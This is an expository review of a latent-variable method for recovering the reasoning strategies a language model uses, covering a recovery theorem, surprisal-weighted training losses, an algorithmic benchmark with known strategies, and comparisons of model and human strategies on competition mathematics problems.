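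One remedy is to restrict what the generator can see. Chen and colleagues show an image generator only a small window of neighboring pixels, so z has to encode the overall shape. A language model limited to the last few tokens might likewise have to get the strategy from z, but it would also lose the subtotals and definitions that later steps use. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that collapse occurs exactly when the generative model leaves z unidentifiable, and proposes generators designed to keep z identifiable. Using one would mean no longer starting the generator from a copy of the base model. The causes of collapse are still debated, and *λ-VAE* (2026) criticizes existing remedies for lacking a unified account of them.

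### The recovery theorem

For a given encoder q, let the cost A(q) be the lowest achievable value of generator gap + β · router gap + λ · C(r,g), over all available routers and generators. When β is below 1, minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing a score:

score(q) = I(Y;Z|X) − A(q) / (1 − β)

Let q\* be the encoder that always reports the true strategy S\*. For a given tolerance δ, an encoder is wrong if its recovery distance from S\*, in either the weak or the strong sense, is at least δ. The margin is the score of q\* minus the highest score that wrong encoders can reach or approach. Altabaa and Lafferty prove that if the margin is positive, every encoder that minimizes the loss is within δ of the true strategy.

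The result holds because an encoder that minimizes the loss scores at least as high as every candidate, including q\*, while a positive margin means that every wrong encoder scores lower than q\*. The minimizer is therefore not a wrong encoder. If the candidates are discrete, so that the nearest wrong one is some fixed distance away, a small enough δ makes the recovery exact.

The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the assumption that the margin is positive, which the theorem doesn't establish for any language model. The theorem does identify the quantity that must favor the true strategy, information minus scaled cost, and it shows that neither informativeness nor simplicity is enough alone.

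The margin is hard to check directly because it involves every wrong encoder. A corollary gives a simpler sufficient condition. Suppose every wrong encoder carries at most γ_I nats of extra information and has a penalty at least γ_A higher than that of q\*. Then the margin is positive whenever γ_A > (1 − β) · γ_I.

In the four-trace example with β = 0.1, the memorized traces carry 0.693 nats more information than the strategy, so the strategy wins only if their penalty is more than 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.624 nats larger. Length carries the same information as the strategy, so the strategy beats it if length has any larger penalty. For a z that never changes, the corollary is stricter than necessary because it requires this constant code to have a larger penalty than the strategy too. Comparing scores directly gives a weaker condition: the constant code carries 0.693 nats less information, so the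 strategy beats it as long as the strategy's penalty is less than 0.624 nats larger.

Raising β toward 1 makes it easier to beat the memorized traces and harder to beat collapse. At β = 0.9, both figures fall to 0.069 nats.

### Whether the true strategy is simpler

Altabaa and Lafferty have in mind a generator that can reuse one template per strategy across all inputs. "Add in pairs" is a single procedure that works for every list, whereas a generator that stores each list's traces separately needs more storage as lists are added. The assumption is reasonable when the alternative is that kind of memorization.

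A four-valued code that means A short, A long, B short and B long on every list is harder to rule out. It carries the full 1.386 nats, and its templates are just as reusable. It may even be simpler, because the generator no longer has to choose a layout at random, so it seems unlikely to be 0.624 nats more complex than the strategy. If training picked this code, it would not have recovered the strategy in the theorem's sense, but an investigator who could recognize the strategies would only have to merge the values in pairs.

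Fleuret (2025) argues in *The Free Transformer* that a generator with a latent variable can be simpler than one without. For example, a hidden coin flip might determine whether a sequence is mostly ones or mostly zeros, with occasional errors. A model given the result of the flip can use one fixed probability for every symbol, while a model without it must infer the result from all the earlier symbols at each step. This supports the theorem's assumption for models trained from scratch, as Fleuret's were. A pretrained model has already learned the harder calculation, so continuing to ignore z requires the least change.

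Fleuret also ran a small experiment that gives some evidence of a bias toward useful structure. Each training string had 64 characters, with one letter repeated eight times at a random position and a 1/16 chance that each character would be replaced by an exclamation mark. Fleuret varied how much information z could carry without a penalty. At the lowest limit, the model did not use z. As the limit rose, z encoded first the position of the letters, then the position and the noise, and finally the entire string. When z encoded the entire string, generation failed because the model relied on an encoder that is absent during generation.

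The position carries about 6 bits per string and the noise about 22, so total information alone would not have led training to capture the position first. Some other bias did, and a simplicity term like C(r,g) is one way to describe it. But the position appeared alone only within a certain range of settings, and Fleuret could tell which range was right because he had designed the data.

### Codes that beat the strategy

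If λ is zero and the networks can fit every code, all the penalties are zero and the score measures only information, so a length category or a formatting marker can score higher than strategy. In the earlier two-label case, where the model used strategy A 60% of the time, length led by only 0.020 nats, and at β = 0.1 an extra penalty of 0.018 nats on length would reverse the result. In such near-ties, a slight preference for simplicity is enough for the theorem, provided it favors strategy.

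Earlier text models settled on superficial features. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, studied recurrent networks trained on news, reviews and questions. Training forced the latent variable z to carry a set amount of information, and researchers had hoped z would capture topic or sentiment. Adding z lowered the reconstruction loss mainly at the first few words and near the end, so z had mostly stored how the text began and how long it was. These models reproduced the first word 2 to 5 times as often as models whose z was the true topic or sentiment label.

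Storing the opening words is less harmful for a proof that opens with "We proceed by induction", because those words identify the method, but the opening words of most solutions don't. Bosc and Vincent reduced the problem by changing the networks, for example by using an encoder that doesn't see word order. This excluded some of the wrong encoders that the theorem considers. Altabaa and Lafferty's encoder is an adapted language model that reads the whole response, so it can represent almost any superficial feature.

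The second kind of failure affects only strong recovery. Labels that swap meanings between inputs are just as informative as consistent ones, so training picks the consistent labeling only if it is less complex. In the earlier case of three strategies and 100 lists, specifying an arbitrary labeling list by list takes about 258 bits, so any reasonable measure of complexity should penalize it heavily. A rule such as "swap two labels when the first number is even" also breaks strong recovery, but it takes only a few bits to specify. The consistent labeling must be less complex than even the simplest labeling of this kind. If the measure assigns them equal complexity, the theorem can guarantee at most weak recovery.

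### Fidelity against simplicity

The complexity term can also make the decomposition less accurate. Altabaa and Lafferty prove that the KL divergence of the base model from the decomposition is at most the generator gap plus the router gap. When λ is above zero, the loss may be lowest with nonzero gaps if they allow a simpler router or generator. For example, the earlier 90-to-10 split between two equally common strategies gives a router gap of 0.51 nats. At β = 0.1 this adds only 0.051 to the loss, so a larger reduction in the complexity term would outweigh it. A low β encourages an informative z, but it also reduces the penalty for errors in the mix of strategies.

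Reducing λ restores accuracy. If the exact router and generator for an encoder are available and have complexity C, the generator gap is at most λC and the router gap is at most λC/β. Both gaps shrink to zero as λ does, but the preference for simplicity, which was supposed to select the strategy, also disappears.

An example with invented complexities shows how narrow the useful range can be. Suppose C is 0 for a decomposition that ignores z, 1 for the strategy, 1.5 for length and 3 for the exact trace, and consider only exact fits. The losses at β = 0.1 are as follows.

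| λ | Nothing | Strategy | Length | The exact trace | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.386 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.439 | The exact trace |
| 0.4 | 1.386 | 1.162 | 1.362 | 1.339 | Strategy |
| 1 | 1.386 | 1.762 | 2.262 | 3.139 | Nothing |

Training picks the strategy only when λ is between 0.312 and 0.624. λ represents biases that the network and the training procedure already have, so in practice nobody sets it.

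### How many samples recovery needs

The theorem assumes that the loss is known exactly. With a finite number of samples, a wrong encoder could look better by chance. Altabaa and Lafferty show that recovery still holds if the sampling error in the loss, after choosing the best router and generator for each encoder, is less than half of (1 − β) times the margin. For finite lists of candidate encoders, routers and generators, a sufficient number of samples is

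n ≥ 2(1 + β)² · log²(1/τ) · log(2N/η) / [(1 − β)² · margin²]

Here N is the number of possible combinations of encoder, router and generator, η is the permitted probability of failure, and τ is the minimum probability that every router must give to every label and every generator to every response. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples required, while the number of candidates has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. With β = 0.1, τ = 0.01, a 5% chance of failure and a million candidates of each kind, a margin of 0.1 nats requires about 286,000 samples and a margin of 0.05 nats requires about 1.1 million.

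These figures suit a problem with only a few possible responses. Since probabilities add up to 1, τ can't exceed one divided by the number of possible responses. With 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log(1/τ) is at least 1,082, and the first of the two figures rises to about 16 billion. Meeting the bound is sufficient but not necessary, and Altabaa and Lafferty mention other assumptions that could replace the minimum probability. The bound shows how the requirement grows as the margin shrinks, but it isn't useful for planning an experiment.

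### From the theorem to a trained network

The complexity term, C, is the hardest part to connect to a real network. Altabaa and Lafferty don't define or measure it for a transformer, so nobody can yet calculate the margin for a trained model. Different definitions could also rank the same decompositions differently. For example, a reusable strategy does well if complexity means description length, but a generator that ignores z does best if it means the amount of change from the base model.

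The theory also differs from the experiments. It assumes a finite set of labels and a separate router and generator, whereas the experiments use a single network for both roles. The experimental loss divides the reconstruction term by the base model's average surprisal and gives more weight to surprising tokens, so the identity doesn't apply to it directly. The division alone changes the neutral value of β, which moves from 1 to 1/H(Y|X) (0.72 in the four-trace example) if all traces have the same length and all tokens the same weight.

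Finally, the theorem concerns the lowest point of the loss, which gradient training may never reach. Altabaa and Lafferty call their analysis preliminary and say they have not formally connected the selection criterion to training dynamics. This matters because training starts close to collapse, where the loss is nearly flat, and a run could stay there even if the margin were large and the true strategy were the unique minimum.

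## An experiment that recovers known strategies in small algorithmic tasks

The recovery theorem describes the minimum of a loss, but a network that starts as a copy of the base model may never reach it. Altabaa and Lafferty therefore tested their method on models whose strategies they already knew. They trained small language models to solve simple problems by several procedures, withheld the procedures' names from the method, and checked whether it could recover the procedures from the models' responses.

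### The training procedure

The method freezes the base model, so its weights no longer change. One copy of the model becomes both router and generator, and a second copy becomes the encoder. Training adjusts only low-rank updates to these copies and a few small added layers. Each training step works as follows:

1. The frozen base model writes a response y to each problem x in a batch.
2. The program records the frozen model's surprisal at each token of y.
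3. The encoder reads the problem and the finished response and outputs a normal distribution over z. The program draws a value of z from it.
4. An added layer turns z into an extra pseudo-token, which feeds into the generator's prediction of every token of y.
5. The router reads the problem alone and outputs its own normal distribution over z.
6. The program computes the loss and adjusts both copies to reduce it.

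The training responses are generated by the base model, not taken from human solutions, so the decomposition describes that model's own mixture of procedures, including its mistakes.

The loss has the same two parts as before, with a modified reconstruction term R:

loss = R + β · KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ r(z|x))

R = (1/c) · average over z of Σ_t a_t · [−log g(y_t | x, z, earlier tokens)]

The constant c is the base model's average surprisal per token, which the program estimates once before training. The weights a_t determine how much each token counts:

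a_t = α/T + (1 − α) · w_t

Here T is the number of tokens in the response. The first part treats all tokens alike, and the second favors tokens that the base model found surprising. The setting α, between 0 and 1, mixes the two. If b_t is the base model's surprisal at token t, then

w_t = b_t^γ · Σ_s b_s / (T · Σ_s b_s^(γ+1))

A larger γ concentrates the weight on the most surprising tokens, and γ = 0 gives uniform weights. The sums rescale the weights so that the base model's weighted surprisal equals its ordinary average surprisal. R therefore averages 1 when the generator ignores z and copies the base model. In general, R is roughly the fraction of the base model's loss that remains when the generator is given z.

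### The weights on a ten-token trace

Take the left-to-right trace for 3, 7, 2 and 8, and suppose the model writes it in ten tokens:

3 | +7 | =10; | 10 | +2 | =12; | 12 | +8 | =20 | end

Real tokenizers would split the text differently. If left-to-right, right-to-left and pairwise addition are equally likely, the opening 3 has a surprisal of 0.405 nats, as before, and the fourth token, 10, has a surprisal of 0.693. The other eight tokens have a surprisal of zero, so the average surprisal is 0.110 nats per token. The traces for the other two procedures have the same average, so c is 0.110 if every problem is like this one.

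With γ = 1, the two branch tokens first receive 0.369 and 0.631 of the weight, in proportion to their surprisal. Rescaling reduces these to about 0.069 and 0.118, and the other tokens get zero. The first branch token therefore gets less weight than the 0.1 that uniform weighting would give every token. The weighted surprisal is 0.069 × 0.405 + 0.118 × 0.693 = 0.110, the same as with uniform weights. With either weighting, R is 1 if the generator ignores z and 0 if z reveals the procedure.

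When the other tokens are fully predictable, surprisal weighting removes the penalty for getting them wrong without increasing the reward for encoding strategy. Altabaa and Lafferty suspect that this caused some loss on low-surprisal tokens in runs that used surprisal weights alone, so they set α above zero. At α = 0.5, the branch tokens get weights of 0.085 and 0.109, and each of the others gets 0.05.

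Weighting matters more when the wording is also uncertain. Suppose the model chooses a semicolon or a line break at the first separator, with even odds, and then sticks to its choice. Or suppose it has no such choice, but each of the eight predictable tokens has a surprisal of 0.1 because the model occasionally writes something else there. The table gives the share of the base model's weighted loss that comes from the two branch tokens, or from the single branch token in right-to-left addition.

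| Other uncertainty | Uniform weights | Surprisal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Separator, left-to-right trace | 61% | 57% |
| Separator, average over the three procedures | 61% | 62% |
| Eight tokens with surprisal 0.1, left-to-right trace | 58% | 89% |

At γ = 1, a token's share of the loss is proportional to the square of its surprisal. Weighting therefore reduces the influence of many slightly uncertain tokens, but it barely reduces the influence of a single formatting choice that is as uncertain as the strategy. It also increases the influence of accidental errors. If one token in the left-to-right trace is an error that the base model makes once in a thousand times, its surprisal is 6.9 nats and it accounts for 99% of the weighted loss on that trace, compared with 86% under uniform weights.

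### Surprising tokens and strategic choices in ordinary reasoning

Whether the weighting would help with ordinary solutions depends on where their surprising tokens fall. Research on "forking tokens" is relevant, although most of it measures entropy, which is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next, rather than the surprisal of the token that appears. At the start of the three-way sum, the entropy is 0.637 nats, while the surprisal is 0.405 nats if a 3 appears and 1.099 nats if an 8 appears. A rare slip has a high surprisal even where the entropy is low.

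Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the term for high-entropy tokens in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They collected over a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). About half had entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% had entropy above 0.672 nats. The highest-entropy tokens included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "assume", while the lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

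They then separately varied the two groups' sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Lowering it at the high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. They also ran RLVR using only the top 20% of tokens by entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this improved a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 7.71 points on AIME 2024 and 11.04 on AIME 2025. An 8-billion-parameter model performed about the same either way.

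These results show that high-entropy tokens matter for accuracy, but not that they determine which procedure the model follows. Most of them probably don't, because there are too many. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so about a fifth of the tokens were roughly as uncertain as a coin flip. A 5,000-token solution would contain about a thousand such tokens, far more than its number of strategic decisions.

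Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, directly measured the overlap between high-entropy tokens and phrases that organize a solution, such as "let's try a different approach". To find these phrases, they grouped short phrases with similar meanings and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most of the tokens in these phrases were among the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens belonged to such a phrase. Many of the rest only varied the wording or a calculation. The 10% figure may understate the share that affects strategy, because a token that commits a proof to induction needn't belong to a common phrase. Even so, weighting tokens by surprisal would probably put much of the weight on tokens unrelated to strategy.

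*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives "company" and "company's" as an example of alternatives that produce high entropy without changing the reasoning. It proposes testing a token more directly by replacing it with a likely alternative, sampling several continuations, and calling the position a fork if enough of them reach a different final answer. This would filter out synonyms, but also strategies that lead to the same answer. For example, replacing the opening 3 with an 8 in the three-way sum changes the procedure but still gives 20. Adapting the test to strategies would require a way to recognize and compare the procedures in the continuations.

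More recent work still uses entropy to find decisions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, defines decision points as positions where entropy exceeds a threshold. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026), which studies an agent that handles several kinds of media, gives some idea of how well this works. In that study, 79.2% of the steps identified as forks had above-average entropy for their run. The exceptions were typically in short runs or on easy questions.

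*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that the highest-entropy tokens in a solution often cluster in one narrow stretch, and that choosing branching points by the entropy of whole sentences worked better than choosing them by token entropy. This held even when the token-based method had to space its points out, so sentence-level uncertainty seems to be a better guide to meaningful decisions. Altabaa and Lafferty's weights use single tokens, and they did not test a sentence-level version.

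### Six task families with known strategies

Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark avoids the problem of wording. It has six families of problems, with three strategies each.

| Task family | Problems | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| List summation | Four single-digit numbers | Left to right; right to left; pairwise |
| Sorting | Five single-digit numbers | Bubble sort; insertion sort; merge sort |
| Grid paths | Shortest routes between two points of a 6 × 6 grid | Right first; down first; alternating |
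| Linear equations | ax + b = c, with integer solutions | Subtract then divide; divide then subtract; inverse operations |
| Base conversion | 1 to 255, into base 2, 4, 8 or 16 | Repeated division; via binary; decomposition into powers |
| Multidigit addition | Two numbers of up to three digits | Right to left with carrying; left-to-right partial sums; rounding |

To create an example, a program picks a family, a problem and one of the three strategies uniformly at random, then writes out the solution in a fixed format. A parser can later check whether a model's trace is valid and identify its strategy. The strategy is ambiguous in a few cases. Left-to-right and right-to-left addition give the same trace on a list that reads the same in both directions, such as 5, 2, 2, 5, but only one list in a hundred is like this.

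The fixed format is the benchmark's main limitation. Each combination of problem and strategy has exactly one trace, so correct responses to a problem differ only in strategy. If z carries information about these responses, it must carry information about strategy, because length and layout do not vary independently of it. The experiment therefore tests whether training escapes latent collapse and whether labels keep their meaning between problems, but it hardly tests whether the method would encode strategy rather than surface detail if both varied.

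In the first stage of training, Altabaa and Lafferty trained language models on the benchmark's traces, which gave them base models that mixed the strategies. In the second, they froze each base model and applied their method to responses sampled from it, without using the strategy labels. The main comparison started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, used a z with 64 dimensions, and covered all six families with a single decomposition. The strategies came from the benchmark, and the experiment did not look for any that Qwen2.5 already used.

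They also ran a larger set of 504 diagnostic runs on base models that started from random weights. These covered seven settings (each family alone and all six together), twelve versions of the reconstruction term, three values of β (1, 0.1 and 0.01) and two schedules for β (constant and gradually increasing).

The main experiment compares five losses. The ELBO baseline uses the ordinary reconstruction loss. The "global scale" loss divides by c and weights all tokens equally. The "token weighting" loss also divides by c but weights tokens by surprisal, and a mixture of the two uses an intermediate α. The fifth loss, an ablation, gives more weight to tokens with *low* surprisal.

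### What training recovered

Before training any decomposition, Altabaa and Lafferty checked whether the base model's activations contained information about strategy. For each family and token position, they trained a linear probe to predict the strategy label. The probes worked across much of the benchmark, especially at positions where the trace showed strategy-specific steps.

This confirms that the activations contain information about the procedure, but it is weak evidence that the model represents a strategy as a plan. Someone reading the traces for 3, 7, 2 and 8 could guess the procedure with 1/3 accuracy before the first token, 2/3 after it and 100% after the fourth. A probe could reach the same accuracy just because the activations encode the text so far. To provide stronger evidence, the probe would have to beat such a reader, for example by predicting the procedure before the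 traces diverge.

Altabaa and Lafferty then score each decomposition on two measures. Distributional fidelity is the share of generated traces that are valid solutions that use one of the known strategies. Strategy alignment is the probability that the generator uses the same strategy on two problems when it receives the same z. To measure it, they draw z from the router on one problem, generate a solution, reuse z on another problem from the same family, and check whether the two solutions use the same strategy.

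The scores appear only in bar charts, but the ranking is clear. The ELBO baseline had high fidelity and low alignment. During its training, fidelity rose while the KL divergence between the encoder and the router collapsed, as expected if the generator had learned to ignore z. Losses that used the base model as a reference achieved high alignment while keeping the traces valid, though in the multi-task runs from random weights this required a small enough β.

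The effect of β is consistent with the loss calculation for the ten-token trace. Under the global-scale loss, a collapsed model, which ignores z, has a loss of 1. If z perfectly records one of three equally likely strategies, the reconstruction loss is zero but the KL divergence is at least 1.10 nats. The total loss is then at least 1.10 at β = 1, which is worse than collapse, but could be as low as 0.11 at β = 0.1.

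A three-valued z whose meaning was shuffled independently on every problem would be just as informative as one with a consistent meaning, but its alignment would be only 1/3. The high alignment shows that training found largely consistent labels, so the network and the training procedure must have favored them, as the recovery theorem's complexity term assumes. This is probably the most important result of the experiment, and it doesn't depend on surprisal weighting.

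The meaning of a region of z is consistent only within a task family. When a single decomposition covered all six families, the same region could mean one strategy in summation and an unrelated one in sorting. A linear classifier could separate the 18 strategies when given both z and the task family, but not when given z alone. If three regions served all six families equally, knowing the region would still leave ln 6 = 1.79 nats of uncertainty about which strategy was in use. The alignment score doesn't detect this because it always compares two problems from the same family. A user can look up the family in the benchmark, but ordinary mathematics has no agreed division into families. It isn't obvious whether a geometry problem and an algebra problem that both allow a proof by contradiction would share a region.

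### The evidence for surprisal weighting

Altabaa and Lafferty offer two pieces of evidence that the weighting helps because it directs z toward strategic choices. The first is the ablation with inverse weights, which weakened alignment. But the inverse weights change more than the emphasis on branch points. They are proportional to one divided by the surprisal, with a small floor to avoid division by zero, and the program rescales them like the ordinary weights. If the floor is 0.001 and the predictable tokens in the ten-token trace have a surprisal of exactly zero, the two branch tokens get weights of 0.135 and 0.079, close to their uniform weights of 0.1, while each predictable token gets a weight of about 55. The reward for encoding strategy is then about the same as under uniform weights, but any disturbance to a predictable token is penalized hundreds of times more heavily.

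In a trained model, the predictable tokens would have small positive surprisals. If these surprisals are all above the floor, every token contributes equally to the weighted loss, and the two branch tokens together contribute only 20%. The ablation therefore weakens the signal from the branch points and makes the penalty elsewhere much stronger, and either change could reduce alignment. It shows that weighting tokens in the wrong direction is harmful. A more direct test of surprisal weights is to compare them with the global-scale loss, which differs only in weighting tokens equally. Altabaa and Lafferty report that variants of their objective also recovered aligned values of z, so the weights may contribute little on traces with a fixed format, as we would expect from the ten-token example.

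The second piece of evidence is that, across all the methods, runs with a lower token-weighted reconstruction loss had higher alignment. Part of that relationship is automatic on this benchmark because only the strategy varies, so the generator can predict a response better than the base model only if z contains information about the strategy. A low reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee consistency between problems, so that part of the relationship isn't automatic.

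The relationship could still help someone choose β without strategy labels. Altabaa and Lafferty report the best run over the values of β for each method. If they judged "best" by alignment, they used the labels to choose β, though not to train. The reconstruction loss is a candidate alternative because it requires only the base model's token probabilities. On ordinary solutions, however, a run could achieve a low reconstruction loss by storing wording in z.

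### A generator with only one strategy

A generator that ignores z can still score 100% on both main scores, alignment and fidelity. If z has no effect and the three strategies are equally likely, two solutions match with probability 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, so 1/3 is the baseline for alignment. But this baseline depends on the mix of strategies. If the generator always added from left to right, every pair of solutions would match, and alignment would be 100%. Fidelity would also be 100%, because it counts valid traces and does not compare the mix of strategies with the base model's.

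Intermediate scores are ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose each value of z produces its own strategy 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. Alignment is then 0.9² + 2 × 0.05² = 0.815. A generator that ignores z gets the same score if it uses one strategy 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time.

Other results make the extreme case unlikely. The training responses come from the base model, which uses all three strategies. A generator that wrote only one of them would assign very low probabilities to about two-thirds of these responses, so its reconstruction loss would be well above the base model's. But the runs with high alignment had low token-weighted reconstruction loss. Plots of the encoder's output also show separate clusters for the strategies within each task family. The generator must therefore be able to write all three strategies when the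 encoder supplies z.

At generation time, though, z comes from the router. If the router put 98% of its probability on one strategy and 1% on each of the others, the average KL divergence would rise from 1.10 to 3.08 nats. At β = 0.01, the extra 1.98 nats would add only 0.02 to the loss, whereas ignoring z altogether would add 1. Training should still correct such a skewed router, because nothing else in the loss obviously encourages the skew. Altabaa and Lafferty also measured how well a linear probe could recover strategies from values of z drawn from the router. The result makes a badly skewed router less likely, but the probe doesn't measure the mix of strategies either.

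A milder distortion is easier to imagine, because the router outputs a single normal distribution while the encoder's values form separate clusters. If three narrow, equally common clusters lay in a row at equal distances, the best-fitting normal distribution would center on the middle one. Assigning each draw to its nearest cluster would give the middle strategy 46% of responses and the outer two 27% each. The shares would stay equal if the clusters formed an equilateral triangle, which is easily possible in 64 dimensions.

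Altabaa and Lafferty don't report the mix of strategies in the generator's outputs, although the parser already identifies the strategy of every valid trace. Counting how often each strategy appears would directly test whether the decomposition preserves the base model's distribution. It would also help to compare alignment for a shared z with alignment for two independently drawn values. For a generator with only one strategy, both figures would be 100%, so the difference would correctly be zero.

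### How fair the ELBO comparison is

Dividing the reconstruction loss by a constant has the same effect on the optimum as changing β. If L is the average loss per token, then

L/c + β · KL = (1/c) · (L + cβ · KL)

The factor 1/c only scales the whole loss, which affects the speed of training but not the location of the minimum. So the global-scale loss at one value of β has the same minimum as the per-token loss at a smaller value, cβ. Any advantage the global-scale loss has over the ELBO baseline could simply mean that the baseline's β was too high.

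How much this matters depends on whether the baseline sums or averages the surprisals of a response's tokens. Altabaa and Lafferty's formula for the ELBO uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum. They describe the reconstruction loss in their experiments as "unnormalized", but that doesn't settle which they used, and many training libraries average over tokens by default. The table shows the value of β at which encoding the strategy stops lowering the loss, assuming three equally likely strategies and no other variation.

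| Reconstruction loss | 10-token traces | 50-token traces |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Average over tokens | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average over tokens, divided by c | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the baseline averages, using z does not lower its loss at two of the three values of β in the diagnostic runs (1 and 0.1), even on ten-token traces. Using z does lower the loss at β = 0.01, but on 50-token traces the baseline's minimum then matches that of the global-scale loss at β = 0.45. This is much less favorable than 0.1 and 0.01, which were also tried with the global-scale loss. A fair test would have to include smaller values of β for the baseline.

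If the baseline sums the loss, its failure is harder to explain. On traces of equal length, the summed loss and the global-scale loss have almost exactly the same minimum when both use β = 0.01, so they should work about equally well. The losses still differ in overall size and in how they treat long traces. A sum gives each task family the same total reward for encoding strategy, while an average gives a smaller reward to families with long traces. Neither difference seems enough to make the baseline fail at every β.

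This uncertainty weakens the evidence that the new loss does something a well-tuned β could not. It doesn't affect the argument that the standard ELBO, at β = 1, doesn't reward a pretrained generator for using z. Dividing by c still reduces tuning, because a given β then has a similar meaning for models and datasets with different levels of surprisal.

### Reusing z on a new problem

The method uses no strategy labels in training, but it does need the base model's token probabilities and weights. It produces a generator with an input, z, that selects a strategy. The alignment test shows how someone could use it. To get pairwise addition, a user can draw values of z on one list until the generator adds in pairs, then reuse that value on other lists. Labeling a few traces by hand would be enough to find a usable value of z for each strategy in the family.

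Changing z changes the strategy, and the same z has a similar effect on other problems, so z does control the written procedure. A user could also try to obtain z by giving the encoder a worked solution and passing its output to the generator. The networks allow this, but the alignment test uses only values drawn from the router.

The benchmark makes the transfer easier than usual. Every strategy has a probability of 1/3 on every problem, so the router doesn't need to treat two problems in a family differently, and a value of z drawn for one problem is equally suitable for the next. On ordinary problems, a strategy that works well for one may be awkward or impossible for another. The experiment doesn't show what the generator would do with a z that corresponds to induction on a problem with nothing to induct over. It might use another method or write an invalid proof.

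Altabaa and Lafferty also suggest that shifting the router's distribution could make some strategies more common without retraining, and that this could help a model explore approaches it rarely uses. They did not test either idea. Rare strategies are likely to be harder to recover than the equally common ones in the benchmark, because the reward for encoding them in z is smaller. If a model uses one of two strategies in only 1% of its responses, knowing the strategy removes 0.056 nats of uncertainty about the response, compared with 1.10 nats in the three-way sum.

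They also leave open-ended reasoning to future work. A written proof can be phrased in many ways, no parser can identify its strategy, and the possible strategies are not limited to a fixed list of three. Anyone who tries the method on such reasoning would first need a reliable way to tell whether two solutions follow the same strategy.

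## Strategies in ordinary solutions to mathematics problems

A program can recognize the procedure in a fixed-format trace, but identifying the strategy in an ordinary solution to a mathematics problem requires a reader who understands the solution. Researchers have used people, LLM judges, and often both together.

### Human strategies for 80 competition problems

*Beyond Accuracy* compares how models and people solve 80 problems from three American competitions, the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME. For each problem, coders collected the solutions posted by people on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and grouped them by their decisive step. This produced 217 strategy families, an average of 2.7 per problem. Pairs of coders worked independently on 30 of the problems and agreed on 93% of their decisions. This figure may be slightly too high, because the coders had used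 different names for the same strategies and matched them up before measuring agreement.

In one problem, a child has two red, three blue and four green cubes, and the task is to count the different towers of eight cubes the child can build, with one cube left over. One strategy is to count the arrangements of all nine cubes, of which there are 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260. Removing the last cube turns each arrangement into a different tower, so there are equally many towers. The other strategy is to count the towers separately for each color of the leftover cube and add the results, 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260.

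The study tested Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model answered every problem twice, once when asked for a solution and once when asked for several distinct strategies. Two AI coders (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) matched each of 924 outputs to one of the families for that problem or marked it as new, and judged whether it was valid. They agreed on the family for 85% of the outputs and on validity for 94%.

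Human coders settled the disagreements and checked samples of the outputs on which the AI coders agreed. In these samples, the humans chose the same family as the AI coders in 85% of 261 cases and gave the same verdict on validity in 99.6% of 267. Agreement between the AI coders is therefore strong evidence about whether a solution is valid, but weaker evidence about which strategy it follows.

| Model | Valid strategies | Human strategies found (of 217) | Problems solved, one solution requested (of 80) | Problems solved, several requested (of 80) |
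|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 | 80 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 128 | 79 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 | 77 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 | 76 | 69 |

Together, the models found 175 of the 217 human strategies and 50 valid new ones. "New" only means missing from the collected solutions. For example, one problem is to find the probability that a walk starting at 0 and moving one step up or down on each of eight coin flips ever reaches 4. Gemini's solution uses the reflection principle, which counts as new even though it is a standard technique for random walks.

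The human list pools the solutions of many people, while each model had one chance to list its strategies, so the gap doesn't show that the models know fewer strategies than a typical competitor. More attempts narrow the gap. On a subset of 20 problems with 55 human strategies, Gemini found 35 in one run and 39 (71%) after three. DeepSeek's count rose from 28 to 38. The study's total of 177 strategies after three runs is the sum of the four models' separate counts, so a strategy that all four found is counted four times.

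### Strategies a model lists and strategies it uses

Gemini listed its 184 strategies when asked for several. They are little evidence of the response distribution for an ordinary request, which a decomposition has to reproduce. A model might list four strategies for a problem and still use the same one in 99% of its ordinary solutions. We can't tell from the study whether this happens, because it collected only one ordinary solution per problem from each model and used those mainly to measure accuracy.

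The strategies in a list aren't independent samples either, because the model conditions each one on those before it and has been instructed to make them different. A strategy's presence in the list shows that the model can produce it, but not how often it would. A response that lists four strategies also has no single value of z.

Asking for several strategies can lower accuracy. A problem counted as solved if any strategy in the list was correct. Even so, when asked for several, Claude failed eight problems that it solved when asked for one solution, and solved only one that it otherwise failed. Its accuracy on geometry problems fell from 100% to 75%. The other three models' accuracy changed little.

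### Labels that apply to one problem only

The coders defined strategy families separately for each problem, so the first family for the cube towers is unrelated to the first family for the coin flips, and a name like "casework" may not mean the same thing in both. An investigator could use these labels to test whether z separates the strategies for each input (weak recovery), but not whether each value of z keeps its meaning across inputs (strong recovery).

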